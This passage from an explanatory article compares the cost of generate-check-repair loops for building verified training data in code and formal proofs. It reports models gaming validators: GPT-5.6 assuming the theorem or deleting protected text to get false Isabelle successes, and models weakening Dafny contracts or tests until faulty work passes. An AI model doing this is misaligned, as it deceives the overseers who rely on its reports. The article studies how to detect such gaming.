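# Generate-check-repair loops for producing verified training data, and their cost compared with human experts

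## How a generate-check-repair loop produces training data

A generate-check-repair loop automatically produces training examples for language models. A model writes a candidate example, and a program such as a compiler or a proof checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives the error report and tries again until the candidate passes or the loop reaches a set limit. Research groups in 2025 and 2026 used such loops mostly for subjects that have few good human-written examples and where people who could write more are expensive to hire.

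### Training data and why experts write so little of it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually come next in the training text more probable. Most of that text is raw material that developers collect in bulk for the first stage, pre-training. The later stage, post-training, uses far fewer examples, which developers choose to show the behaviour they want from the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens of text in pre-training and 45 billion in post-training, which is less than 1% as much.

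A post-training example often consists of a request and a good answer to it. In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) pair the description of a programming problem with a program that solves it, and train the model only on the program's tokens. Training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples like this is called fine-tuning. It makes the model more likely to reproduce the methods in those programs, including any faults, so faulty programs have to be removed before training.

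Developers already use models to write much of this material. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic data, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). The alternative is to collect what people have written, but in some fields that is very little. CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems, has 3.2 million samples in Python but only 10,800 in Julia, a language for scientific computing.

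Formal verification, which means proving with a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification for every allowed input, has much less data to train on. A specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what the program must do. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 779 GitHub results for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, against more than 5 million repositories for popular languages. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a nearly complete collection of open-source systems verified with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The collection contains eight systems, with under 200,000 lines in total.

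The numbers are small because the proofs take so much labour. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a working day for each line of the program. Erfan and colleagues put the effort at eleven person-years; the difference probably depends on whether one counts the proof tools that the team had to build first. Writing such proofs by hand takes PhD-level training, and Kleppmann guesses, while saying he has no data, that a few hundred people in the world can do it. The seL4 figures date from 2009, and the strongest models can now write proofs about real systems, but smaller and cheaper models still lack examples to learn from.

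### One pass through the loop

Samaraweera and colleagues built a simple version of the loop for Julia and for Ballerina, a language for network services that barely appears in models' training text. Each seed, or starting point, is a description of an algorithmic problem together with tests. A model (Claude Code or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the problem's difficulty) writes a candidate program. The validator, the program that automatically accepts or rejects candidates, runs it against the tests in a sandbox. If the candidate fails to compile or crashes, the error report is the compiler's or runtime's message. If it runs but gives a wrong answer, the report is a single failed test with the expected and actual output. In each repair round, the model gets the problem, its failed program and the report, and writes a new version. When a version passes every test, the problem and program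 are added to the dataset. If the repair rounds run out first, the seed produces no example. The loop produced fewer than 1,000 accepted examples per language.

One of the Julia problems asks for the sum of a number's digits. The first candidate removes the last digit, adds it to a total and repeats while the number is above zero. It compiles but fails all four tests. After one repair round, the model writes a program that drops any minus sign, converts the number to text and adds up the digits. This program passes all four tests, returning 6 for 123, 15 for −456, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1000.

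Negative numbers and modular arithmetic, which Samaraweera and colleagues blame for the first failure, cannot fully explain it, because the first program gets 123, 0 and 1000 right when worked through by hand. The more likely cause is that the program defines a function named sum_digits, while the tests, at least as printed with the second attempt, call sum_of_digits. The model rewrote the whole program, which fixed both the function name and the handling of negative numbers.

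Some loops keep more than the final answer. The pipeline behind *InCoder-32B* (2026), a model for industrial code, stores the failed attempt, the error report and the corrected solution as one example, so that the trained model learns to read a tool's output and act on it. VeruSyn, the loop for Verus proofs in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, stores two kinds of example, programs that pass on the first try and pairs of a failed program and its repaired version. Other loops send cases they can't repair to people. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns procedure manuals into test cases for evaluating AI agents, not training them. It tries up to five rounds of repair and then offers the case to a human reviewer.

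### What a pass establishes

Two examples can both be "verified" and deserve very different degrees of trust, because the word means only that some named validator accepted them.

A parser or compiler can show that a candidate is well formed, but not that it is correct. Both digit programs would pass, and so would one that returns 7 for every number. In *KForge* (2025), a system in which models write programs for AI chips, each attempt ends in one of five outcomes: no code, code that does not compile, code that crashes, code that runs but gives wrong results, and correct code. A compiler catches only the first two. Detecting a crash requires running the program, and detecting a wrong result also requires a known answer.

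A program can pass its tests without doing what was intended, because tests only check particular inputs. Suppose the digit problem had no test for −456, and the first candidate had the right function name. The candidate would pass every test and enter the dataset as a verified solution, and a model trained on it would learn a digit sum that returns 0 for every negative number. The request was for any given number, but the tests would cover only numbers from zero up, and no step of the loop compares the two.

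Defective programs pass the checks in some widely used material. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) audited a public collection of paired correct and buggy programs. In 533 of the pairs, from a benchmark of short Python tasks, the tests were inside a function that the checking code never called, so a program passed if its file loaded. All 533 reference solutions passed, and so did 252 of the buggy programs. When Farrag called the tests, every buggy program failed, and so did 26 of the reference solutions. Stronger tests let fewer defective programs through but still missed some. Of 424 programs that passed the best public tests for their tasks, 79 were later found to be defective, though 29 of these fail only at the limits of what a number type can hold.

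A proof checker establishes that a program meets its stated specification on every input the specification allows. Verus, for instance, takes a condition on the inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the output condition holds whenever the input condition does. It often needs hints from the programmer or the model. The first digit-sum program fails against a specification that requires the sum of the decimal digits for every integer, even if nobody thought of trying −456. Kleppmann thinks proof writing suits language models because an invented proof does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

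The loop can still accept a useless program if the specification is too weak. For example, a specification that requires only a result of at least zero accepts a program that always returns 0. Erfan and colleagues call this vacuous verification. In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) test each specification against known answers to catch it. The grading scheme in *Re:Form* (2025) also accounts for weak specifications, with four ranks: syntax error, syntactically correct, verified, and verified with a stronger specification than the reference one.

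A language model can also act as the judge, but its verdicts are not proofs. Farrag asked six current models whether short programs were correct. Overall, they rejected 10.6 percent of the programs labeled correct, ranging from 1.9 percent for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8 percent for GPT-6 Luna, and accepted 1.0 percent of the buggy ones. In a loop, a false rejection discards a good example or sends it for needless repair, and a false acceptance puts a bad one into the dataset. A model judge has the advantage of working from the request itself, whereas a test suite or proof checker works only from someone's translation of it. When Farrag corrected the labels, chiefly by removing programs with demonstrated defects, the false rejection rate fell to 3.7 percent, because many of the rejected programs had real faults that the tests had missed.

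### What an accepted example costs

Every model call costs money, even when its output is rejected, so the useful figure is the cost per accepted example, which is the total spending on a batch divided by the number of examples accepted. This cost depends on the first-pass rate p (the share of candidates that pass before any repair), the chance r that a repair round makes a failed candidate pass, and the maximum number of repair rounds K.

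A seed produces nothing only if the first candidate fails, with probability 1 − p, and all K repairs then fail too, with probability (1 − r)^K. The yield, meaning the share of seeds that end as accepted examples, is therefore:

yield = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)^K

Every seed takes one call. With probability 1 − p it needs a first repair, with probability (1 − p)(1 − r) it needs another, and so on up to K. Summing the series gives the expected number of calls:

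calls per seed = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − r)^K) / r

The cost per accepted example is the number of calls divided by the yield, times the price of a call. This excludes the cost of running the validator, which is tiny for a compiler but not always for a proof checker.

Instead of repairing a failed candidate, the loop can discard it and generate a new one from scratch. If each attempt passes with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure on this fact, dividing the price of an attempt by its success rate. Capping the number of attempts lowers the yield but still leaves an average of 1/p calls per accepted example. The table compares the two approaches for an easy and a hard seed, with K = 3.

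| | Easy seed | Hard seed |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass rate p | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Repair success r | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Yield | 92.5% | 53.9% |
| Calls per seed | 2.05 | 3.20 |
| Calls per accepted example | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Calls per accepted example, fresh draws only | 2.5 | 10 |

Repair saves about a tenth of the calls on the easy seed and two fifths on the hard one. Even so, most of the calls on hard seeds go to failures. In a batch of 100 hard seeds, 46 never pass and use four calls each, which makes 184 of the batch's 320 calls. Anand and colleagues had a roughly similar yield, keeping 285 of 703 generated test cases (41 percent) without having reviewers work through the rest.

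Model calls can cost very little. Samaraweera and colleagues list the tokens they bought to generate their data, which come to about $35. This total seems to cover one language, and if so, each of the fewer than 1,000 accepted examples cost at least 3.5 cents.

Whether repair beats fresh draws comes down to a simple comparison. Write S for the expected number of repair rounds after a failed first attempt, (1 − (1 − r)^K)/r. Calls per seed are then 1 + (1 − p)S, and the yield is p + (1 − p)rS. Repair is cheaper when calls divided by yield is less than 1/p, that is, when

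p + p(1 − p)S < p + (1 − p)rS

Cancelling the common terms leaves p < r, so if every call costs the same, repair lowers the cost per accepted example only when r exceeds p, whatever the number of rounds. The hard seed gains so much because its r is twice its p. With p = 0.4 and r = 0.2, the loop would need 3.6 calls per accepted example, compared with 2.5 for fresh draws. Repair calls also tend to cost more because the prompt includes the failed program and the error report. If a repair call costs c times as much as a first call, the condition becomes r > cp.

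Experiments disagree on whether it is better to repair a failed attempt or generate a new one. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that small code models did better with new attempts than with repair, and used fewer tokens. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) reports that repair did better for proofs written in Lean, given equal running time.

Treating r as constant is a simplification. If r were constant and greater than p, each extra round would lower the cost per accepted example, and the loop should never stop. In practice, *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) found across several programming tools that most of the gain comes in the first three or four rounds.

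A constant p is also unrealistic, because seeds differ in difficulty and those that have failed once are harder on average. In an equal mix of the easy and hard seeds above, the first-pass rate is 25 percent, but a fresh draw after a failure succeeds only 22 percent of the time. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) therefore compares repair with the success rate of a fresh draw made after a failure. If every failed attempt leaves something to repair, repair is the better choice under its condition when r exceeds that rate. In the mixed batch, a repair that works 23 percent of the time is a better use of the second call than a fresh draw, even though that is below the first-pass rate.

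## Repairing a failed attempt, trying afresh or discarding it

When a validator rejects a candidate, the pipeline can return it to the model with the error report, generate a new candidate from the same seed, or abandon the seed and spend the money on others. By the cost formulas above, repair is better than generating a new candidate when it succeeds more often for the same money. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of when that happens, although few compared the two directly.

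### What each repair round adds

Kiecker and colleagues studied the length of the loop. They tested four published programming tools that repair their own output and a plain loop that imitates a person pasting error messages into a chat. INTERVENOR and OpenCodeInterpreter write short programs from descriptions, LDB translates programs between languages, and CASCADE and the plain loop write test cases. OpenCodeInterpreter ran in two versions, with and without the tests in its first prompt. They ran each of the five with three inexpensive models: Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They allowed up to ten repair rounds and recorded the share of tasks completed after each one. The table gives the relative growth of that share from one round to the next, averaged over the models.

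| Tool | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Largest gain in rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| CASCADE | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
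| LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gains in the table are relative increases in the number of tasks passed, not the success rates of repairs. If 80 of 100 tasks pass at first and a round of repair fixes 5 of the other 20, the table shows a gain of 6.3 percent, although the repair worked a quarter of the time.

The gain of 871 percent is due more to what the first prompt left out than to repair itself. Without the tests, the model has to guess what they check until it sees the first error report. If the prompt includes the tests from the start, the first round adds only 4.6 percent, and the two versions behave almost alike after that. A fuller prompt could therefore provide part of the gain that a loop gets from repair.

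Every tool makes most of its gains in the first three or four rounds and improves little after the fifth to seventh. The plain loop is slower than the rest. Compounding its gains puts it at roughly four fifths of its final level after three rounds and nine tenths after four, so a limit of three would have lost about a fifth of its successes. On LDB, Qwen3.5 started near 30 percent and Gemma 4 near 85 percent, but both curves flattened at about the same height. Kiecker and colleagues infer that the design of the feedback shapes the curve more than the model does.

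All three models in the study are cheap, and a stronger model may need fewer rounds. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat the runs for every combination of tool and model, so a gain of half a percent in round 8 could easily be noise. They also did not compare repair with using the same number of calls on fresh attempts.

The completion curve can also flatten when repair is not getting worse. For the easy seeds in the earlier cost table, 40 percent of candidates pass at first and each repair works half the time. Completion rises from 40 to 70, 85 and 92.5 percent over three rounds, with relative gains of 75, 21 and 9 percent. The gains shrink because fewer failures remain, but each repaired example still takes two repair calls on average. Deciding when to stop requires tracking the share of failures that each round repairs, which relative gains alone do not show.

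### Two pipelines that rely on repair

In *InterWebCoder*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) used repair to build training data for models that write interactive web pages. A software agent first carries out a task on a real website, such as following a company on a networking site, and records every action and a screenshot of every state. A coding model then writes a clean, self-contained page that should behave the same way, along with a test script that clicks through it. A validator runs the script in a browser and accepts the page only if every test passes and the screenshots are, on average, at least 90 percent similar to the recorded ones.

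A failure can come from the page or the script, and the loop repairs only the part at fault. Fixed rules decide the clear cases. The page is at fault if it lacks a button that the test specification requires, and the script is at fault if it crashes before it starts. A language model judges the rest. Xiao and colleagues capped the loop at four rounds because the gains levelled off there.

They tested repair on 249 randomly chosen tasks. It raised the pass rate from 28.92 to 91.16 percent and the token cost from 3.4 to 6.0 cents per task. If those costs cover every task attempted, repair cut the cost per accepted page from about 11.9 cents to 6.6, and each additional page it produced cost about 4 cents, a third of the cost of getting one through fresh attempts. In the full run, 1,736 of 2,058 tasks (84.35 percent) produced accepted examples. This rate is probably lower because of the screenshot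 check, which the 91 percent does not seem to include.

Here too, better information at the start helped. When the model that wrote the test scripts could see the relevant parts of the page's code, the share of scripts that passed without repair rose from 15.66 to 28.92 percent, and the cost fell slightly.

The loop's weak point is that it may rewrite the test. Before repair, the largest group of failures, 99 of 210, were ambiguous mismatches in which either the page misbehaved or the test was too strict. A language model decides which is at fault, and if it wrongly picks the test, the loop would relax a sound test until a faulty page passes.

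*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model does all the checking. The loop produced 28,683 pairs of answers, one good and one deliberately flawed, to questions in medicine, law, finance, writing and instruction-following. Li and colleagues built the dataset for evaluation and forbid training on it, but the loop is the same kind used to produce training data. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, GPT-4.1 checks it against a list of criteria and explains any failure, and Gemini revises, for at most five rounds. Good answers took 2.3 rounds on average, and under 3 percent never passed. Flawed answers were harder because each had to violate the chosen criteria and satisfy all the others. They took 3.1 rounds on average, and about 8 percent never passed, more often because they broke a criterion they should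 have met than because their flaws were too subtle. Li and colleagues discarded every answer that never passed.

The researchers inspected 100 accepted pairs and agreed with the labels on 92. Wrong labels that the validator accepts may therefore do more damage than the few seeds the loop cannot finish.

Li and colleagues also tried making their pairs from fresh samples, drawing 32 answers per question and keeping the best and the worst. These pairs did not work as a test. GPT-5 picked the better of its own answers only 27 percent of the time, worse than guessing, which Li and colleagues attribute to differences in length and style unrelated to the criteria. Revising a near miss is more promising when two examples must differ in exactly one respect, since independent samples differ in many.

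### Repair against fresh attempts

Neither of these pipelines included a comparison of repair and new attempts at the same seeds at equal cost. Kiecker and colleagues note that Olausson and colleagues had already compared repair with extra independent samples at similar computing budgets.

*Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a matched comparison of repair and fresh attempts for simulated household robots. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra chooses a task, the objects and a kitchen layout, and the simulator tries to build the scene. If that fails, the agent can either revise the configuration using the error report or draw a new one. Repair saved 97.2 percent of the initial candidates, compared with 96.5 percent for fresh draws, but it raised the time per saved task from 21.6 to 23.3 seconds and model calls per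 saved task from 0.12 to 0.31.

For every 1,000 candidates, repair saved seven more tasks and used about 1,800 more seconds and 185 more model calls. Each additional task therefore took over four minutes, about twelve times the average time, and about 26 calls.

The reason may be that most failures had little to do with the candidate. In the main run of 20,323 construction attempts, 3,873 produced no saved task, and Wang and colleagues attribute 3,441 of those to failures of the worker processes that build the scenes. An error report helps little when the fix is to run the job again. Saving a task is also a weak test. Only 62.26 percent of attempts passed the physical checks, and a robot-controlling agent completed about 38 percent of the tasks it tried. Repair might help more with these harder checks, but the comparison covers only whether tasks were saved.

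For proofs, the evidence leans more towards repair. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on twelve broken proofs in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. Six had failed during real development, and the researchers made the other six by deleting working proofs. Each workflow had 36 runs, three on every proof. With one attempt per run, the model produced 22 valid repairs. Showing it the original error message raised that only to 24. With up to four attempts and Isabelle's messages after each failure, it produced 32 valid repairs, or 31 when it also saw the original error at the start.

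The 22 repairs took 36 requests and the 32 took 52, or about 1.6 requests per valid proof in both cases. Fresh attempts with a success rate of 22 in 36 would take the same number of requests per proof, so repair did not reduce that number, but it did produce more proofs from a fixed set of seeds.

It is less clear how much of that came from the feedback. Woodcock and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra attempts. Their results for individual proofs allow a rough estimate. If each proof kept the success rate of its three single attempts, four fresh attempts at each would give about 28 valid repairs out of 36, so more than half of the gain could come from trying again. But a theorem about renaming rules failed in all six single-attempt runs and succeeded in five of the six runs that combined repair with access to the whole file, which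 is hard to explain by luck.

Repair also brought a failure that single attempts did not. Of the 144 final candidates that Isabelle accepted, six were false successes, in which the model had changed text it was not allowed to change. In one, it added the statement to be proved as an assumption, which makes the proof trivial. In the other five, it deleted protected text around the proof. All six came from the two workflows that allowed several attempts and edits anywhere in the file, where they made up 8.7 percent of accepted candidates. Isabelle accepted them because each altered file was valid, but in a data pipeline they would enter the dataset as verified proofs of theorems that had not been proved.

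Woodcock and colleagues caught false successes with a second program that compares every protected byte with the original. They also had the model return only a proof body, which gave 29 valid repairs and no false successes. This workflow used about 13 percent more tokens than the comparable one with full access, and it never solved the renaming theorem.

### Unusual cases and small models

*CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) generates texts such as clinical notes from facts that a program draws from a statistical model of causes and effects. The language model must put the facts into prose without changing them, but it tends to make the same kind of error repeatedly, turning a patient's unlikely combination of findings into a more ordinary one. A verifier extracts the facts from the text, and the feedback lists each discrepancy, for instance that the note reports no fever although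 the specified temperature is 39°C.

On a 37-variable model of intensive-care monitoring, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded at the first attempt on 82 percent of typical cases but only 18 percent of atypical ones, which have a low probability under the statistical model. For atypical cases, the table compares the results with feedback to an upper limit for fresh attempts. The limit assumes that all cases are equally hard. Because some are harder than others, fresh attempts would do worse than the limit.

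| Model | First attempt | 5 attempts with feedback | 5 fresh draws, at most | 10 attempts with feedback | 10 fresh draws, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 72% | 63% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22% | 76% | 71% | 89% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 23% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 28% | 18% | 49% | 34% |

Within five attempts, feedback beats even the most generous estimate for fresh draws with all four models. The small models benefit most in relative terms, but after ten attempts they leave 42 to 51 percent of the atypical cases unfinished, compared with 11 to 12 percent for the large ones. None of these models is recent, and a current one would probably succeed more often on its first attempt. Feedback should still matter most where a model makes the same mistake every time.

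Discarding the failures would also leave atypical cases underrepresented in the dataset. The overall success rates imply that about a quarter of the cases were atypical. If the pipeline had kept only Llama 3.1 70B's passing first attempts, atypical cases would have made up about 7 percent of the accepted texts. After ten attempts with feedback, they make up about 23 percent. Cheng and colleagues log every case that never passes, so users can see what is missing.

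For a pipeline that cannot afford a large model for every case, they suggest letting an 8B model try first and sending a 70B model only the atypical cases that the 8B model fails. They report that this cuts spending on the 70B model to about one eleventh. The calculation assumes that only 6 percent of cases are atypical, rather than a quarter, so the saving is probably smaller.

An overly strict validator can make repair harmful. For free-text facts, Cheng and colleagues use a small classifier to decide whether the note implies the fact. When they raised its threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, the share of accepted texts with a factual error fell from 1.8 to 0.8 percent. But the classifier rejected 22 percent of correct texts instead of 4 percent, and rewriting them introduced new errors. Accuracy across the dataset dropped from 99.1 to 94.3 percent.

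### Discarding what fails

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) does not repair failed attempts. Its pipeline produces tasks for training agents that fix software. It starts from a working codebase whose tests mostly pass, plants a bug, and runs the tests again. If at least one test that used to pass now fails, the pipeline keeps the bug as a task, because the same tests can later show whether an agent has fixed it. Otherwise it discards the candidate. The pipeline produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects, using five methods. In the table, the cost per kept bug is the model cost per candidate divided by the yield.

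| Method | How it makes a bug | Tasks | Yield | Model cost per candidate | Model cost per kept bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | A model inserts a bug into a function | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ |
| LM Rewrite | A model rewrites a function from its header and description | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 11.2¢ |
| PR Mirror | A model undoes a past change to the project | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 16.4¢ |
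| Procedural | A program makes a random edit, such as removing a loop | 15,641 | 40.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Combine | A program merges several bugs from the same file or module | 10,092 | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is little reason to repair a failed LM Modify candidate, because a new one costs less than half a cent and works more than half the time. Repair would make more sense for PR Mirror, where candidates cost over 5 cents each and two thirds of them fail, but Yang and colleagues did not try repairing them.

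Bugs that are cheap to make are not always the best value. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on successful solutions to each kind of task and tested it on real software problems. It solved 5.7 percent of them after training on LM Modify tasks, 9.2 percent after PR Mirror tasks and 8.6 percent after procedural bugs, which are made without a model. The procedural result is within the margin of error of the best.

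Discarding failed candidates also skews the data towards well-tested code. A candidate can fail because it contains no real bug, or because no test covers the code it broke. The pipeline cannot distinguish these cases, so it discards real bugs in poorly tested code.

Yang and colleagues put the cost of the dataset at $1,360, or 2.7 cents per task. Of this, $1,000 was spent on generating bugs, $160 on agents that installed the projects, and $200 on written bug reports for 10,000 of the tasks. Reports for the other 40,000 would add $800 to $1,000 at the same rates. The $1,360 also excludes the machine time for testing about 100,000 candidates, at up to two minutes each, and about 20 hours of one researcher's work.

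The largest cost missing from the $1,360 is that of the solutions. A planted bug becomes a training example only when an agent has fixed it, and Yang and colleagues ran stronger models 17,906 times on 8,686 of the tasks to collect fixes. Only 36 percent of those runs succeeded, and after filtering, 5,016 solutions went into the final training set. They capped each run at $2, so the total could have reached about $36,000, or $7 per solution used. The true figure is probably lower, but it could still be far more than $1,360.

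Singha, Boateng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs*, show why a corrected formula that runs may still need a second check. Each of their examples contains a spreadsheet table, a formula that produces an error, a corrected formula and the user's request. They took Excel forum posts that had an accepted answer and ran both formulas to confirm that one produced an error and the other did not. When people reviewed the samples that passed, only a third met all the requirements. Some corrected formulas did not do what the user wanted, and some tables included the expected answers.

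After correcting these seeds by hand, Singha and colleagues had a model write new examples from each one. They ran the examples in a formula engine, then had a language model judge whether each corrected formula matched the request. They discarded samples that failed either check, leaving 618. Repair would have been awkward here, because a formula that runs but answers the wrong question produces no error message to guide the fix.

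### Matching the choice to the failure

The cheapest improvement is a fuller prompt for the first attempt, which leaves fewer failures to repair, retry or discard. OpenCodeInterpreter solved far more tasks at the first attempt when its prompt included the tests. InterWebCoder gained less from showing the relevant page code to the model that wrote the test script, which reduced failures before repair from 210 to 177 of 249 tasks. The fuller prompt still lowered the cost per task because fewer candidates needed repair.

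Fresh attempts suit failures that are mostly accidental, such as a crashed simulator, and seeds on which the model usually succeeds. The model is also less likely to tamper with the problem than during a repair, because it never sees what made the earlier attempt fail.

Repair suits errors that the model would make again on a fresh attempt, if the checker's report identifies them. It is more useful when seeds are scarce or expensive, as with recorded website sessions, and when the dataset needs the unusual cases. The pipeline should then decide in advance what the model may edit, and set the number of rounds by the share of failures that each round still repairs.

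Discarding failed attempts makes sense when seeds are plentiful and each candidate costs a cent or less. It is a poor choice when rare or difficult seeds fail more often, because the dataset then underrepresents those cases, and the gap can't be seen from the accepted examples.

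## ATLAS: verified Dafny programs and the effect of problem difficulty

ATLAS, a pipeline that generates verified Dafny programs, shows how much discarding unfinished seeds can skew a dataset towards easy problems. Bakšys and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Amazon Web Services ran ATLAS on about 12,800 programming-contest problems and obtained 2,751 verified programs.

### How Dafny checks a program

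In Dafny, the programmer writes a program and its specification in the same file. The specification of a single method is its contract. It consists of preconditions, which must hold when the method starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. The official guide to Dafny sets a method called Max, which returns the larger of two integers, as an exercise. This is one solution:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
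  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a > b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

The two "ensures" lines are postconditions, which require the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. Dafny translates the claim that the code meets these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver, which tries to prove them for all integers. Max is simple enough for Z3 to succeed without help.

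Without the second postcondition, a method that returns |a| + |b| also verifies. The sum is at least a because |a| ≥ a and |b| ≥ 0, and it is at least b for the same reason. Given 2 and 5, it returns 7, which satisfies the weakened contract.

Max needs no precondition because any two integers have a maximum, but a method that finds the largest number in a list needs one because an empty list has no largest number. Its contract would start with "requires |s| > 0", so Dafny must be able to prove that the list is not empty wherever the method is called. A contract can also be too weak because its preconditions exclude too many inputs. If the list had to contain exactly one number, a method that returned the first item would verify.

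The list version also needs proof hints. The solver cannot step through a loop that may run any number of times, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. Here the invariant is that the stored value is the largest of the items read so far. When the loop ends, it has read every item, so the invariant implies the postcondition. Other hints include assertions, which give the solver intermediate facts to prove, and arguments that a loop must end. Some hints look pointless. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) describe a proof that succeeded only after they added a line stating that an array equals its own slice from beginning to end.

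Hints are much shorter than full proofs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. But writing hints still takes a knowledge of logic that most programmers lack.

Verification can fail because the program is wrong or because the solver needs another hint, and the official Dafny guide warns that the two causes are hard to tell apart. A model repairing a program from Dafny's error messages may therefore change code that was already correct.

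### From a contest problem to a frozen contract

Each seed is a problem from TACO-verified, a collection that covers sites such as LeetCode, Codeforces and HackerRank. Each problem has a Python solution and tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. A model reads the Python solution and writes a Dafny method signature, which names the method and gives the types of its inputs and outputs. It then writes the preconditions and postconditions, converts the tests to Dafny and adds more tests. In one problem, the program must check whether a string is a palindrome. The original tests include "aba", which should return true, and the model added a string of random letters that should return false.

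The Dafny compiler checks the contract and tests for syntax errors. If it finds any, a judge model turns the error messages into advice for the next attempt. This continues until the contract and tests compile or the repair budget runs out. ATLAS then freezes the contract, as in theorem proving, where a proof attempt may not alter the theorem. Otherwise, a model that could not finish a proof might make the problem easier, as GPT-5.6 did when Woodcock and colleagues let it edit whole Isabelle files.

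Next, a model writes the code and the proof hints. Bakšys and colleagues found that frontier models struggled to write only these parts when a contract contained several helper definitions. They therefore let the model rewrite the whole file and put the result through three checks:

1. Every method and helper definition must keep exactly its original preconditions and at least its original postconditions. Extra postconditions are harmless because they only demand more of the code, whereas an extra precondition could exclude the difficult inputs.
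2. Dafny must verify the complete program.
3. The compiled program must pass all the tests.

The rule about preconditions and postconditions doesn't stop a model from changing the helper definitions they rely on. In the palindrome program, the main postcondition requires the answer to match a helper called isStringPalindrome. A model could redefine that helper as true for every string and leave the postcondition untouched. Here, the helper's own postconditions prevent this by fixing its meaning, and a method that always returned true would also fail the random-letter test. A contract with few tests and a helper without postconditions would have less protection. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a later system for writing verified Dafny programs, adds a model that reviews each file for this kind of redefinition. The system also rejects any file containing a command that makes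 the verifier accept a claim without proof.

### Repair makes contracts weaker

Freezing a contract prevents changes only after the model has finished writing it. Bakšys and colleagues found that the contracts were often too weak to begin with, especially in their postconditions, and that rounds of error correction weakened them further. This is probably because a compiler can detect errors in the conditions a contract contains, but not conditions that are missing. A model can therefore clear an error by deleting the faulty postcondition, which is usually easier than correcting it.

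In one example, the method decides whether a list of numbers is an arithmetic progression, meaning that neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount. The model wrote correct code, but the contract required only that the list have at least three items and included no postcondition. Verification therefore shows only that the program does not crash, for instance by reading past the end of the list.

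Other papers report the same problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) cites studies in which models weakened specifications. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of specifications that models had translated between verification languages and found that a handful had trivial solutions. Some of these had lost conditions in translation, but others were already incomplete in the human-written original.

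### Soundness, contradiction and perturbation lemmas

To detect weak contracts, ATLAS turns each test into small lemmas, which are statements for the verifier to prove. The lemmas work as follows for a test of Max with inputs 2 and 5 and expected output 5.

A soundness lemma assumes these inputs and this output, and Dafny tries to prove the postconditions. If the proof fails, the contract may be rejecting a correct answer. For example, a contract that requires the result to be greater than both inputs would reject a correct output of 5 when one of the inputs is 5.

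A contradiction lemma assumes that the postconditions hold but the output is not 5, and tries to derive a contradiction. This works with the full contract, because the output must be 2 or 5 and 2 is too small. With the weak contract, the output could be 7, so there is no contradiction.

A perturbation lemma replaces the expected output with a specific wrong one, chosen by a model, and tests whether the postconditions can still be proved. If they can, the contract wrongly accepts that output. The table compares the full contract with the weak one, which lacks the second postcondition.

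| Lemma | Full contract | Weak contract |
|---|---|---|
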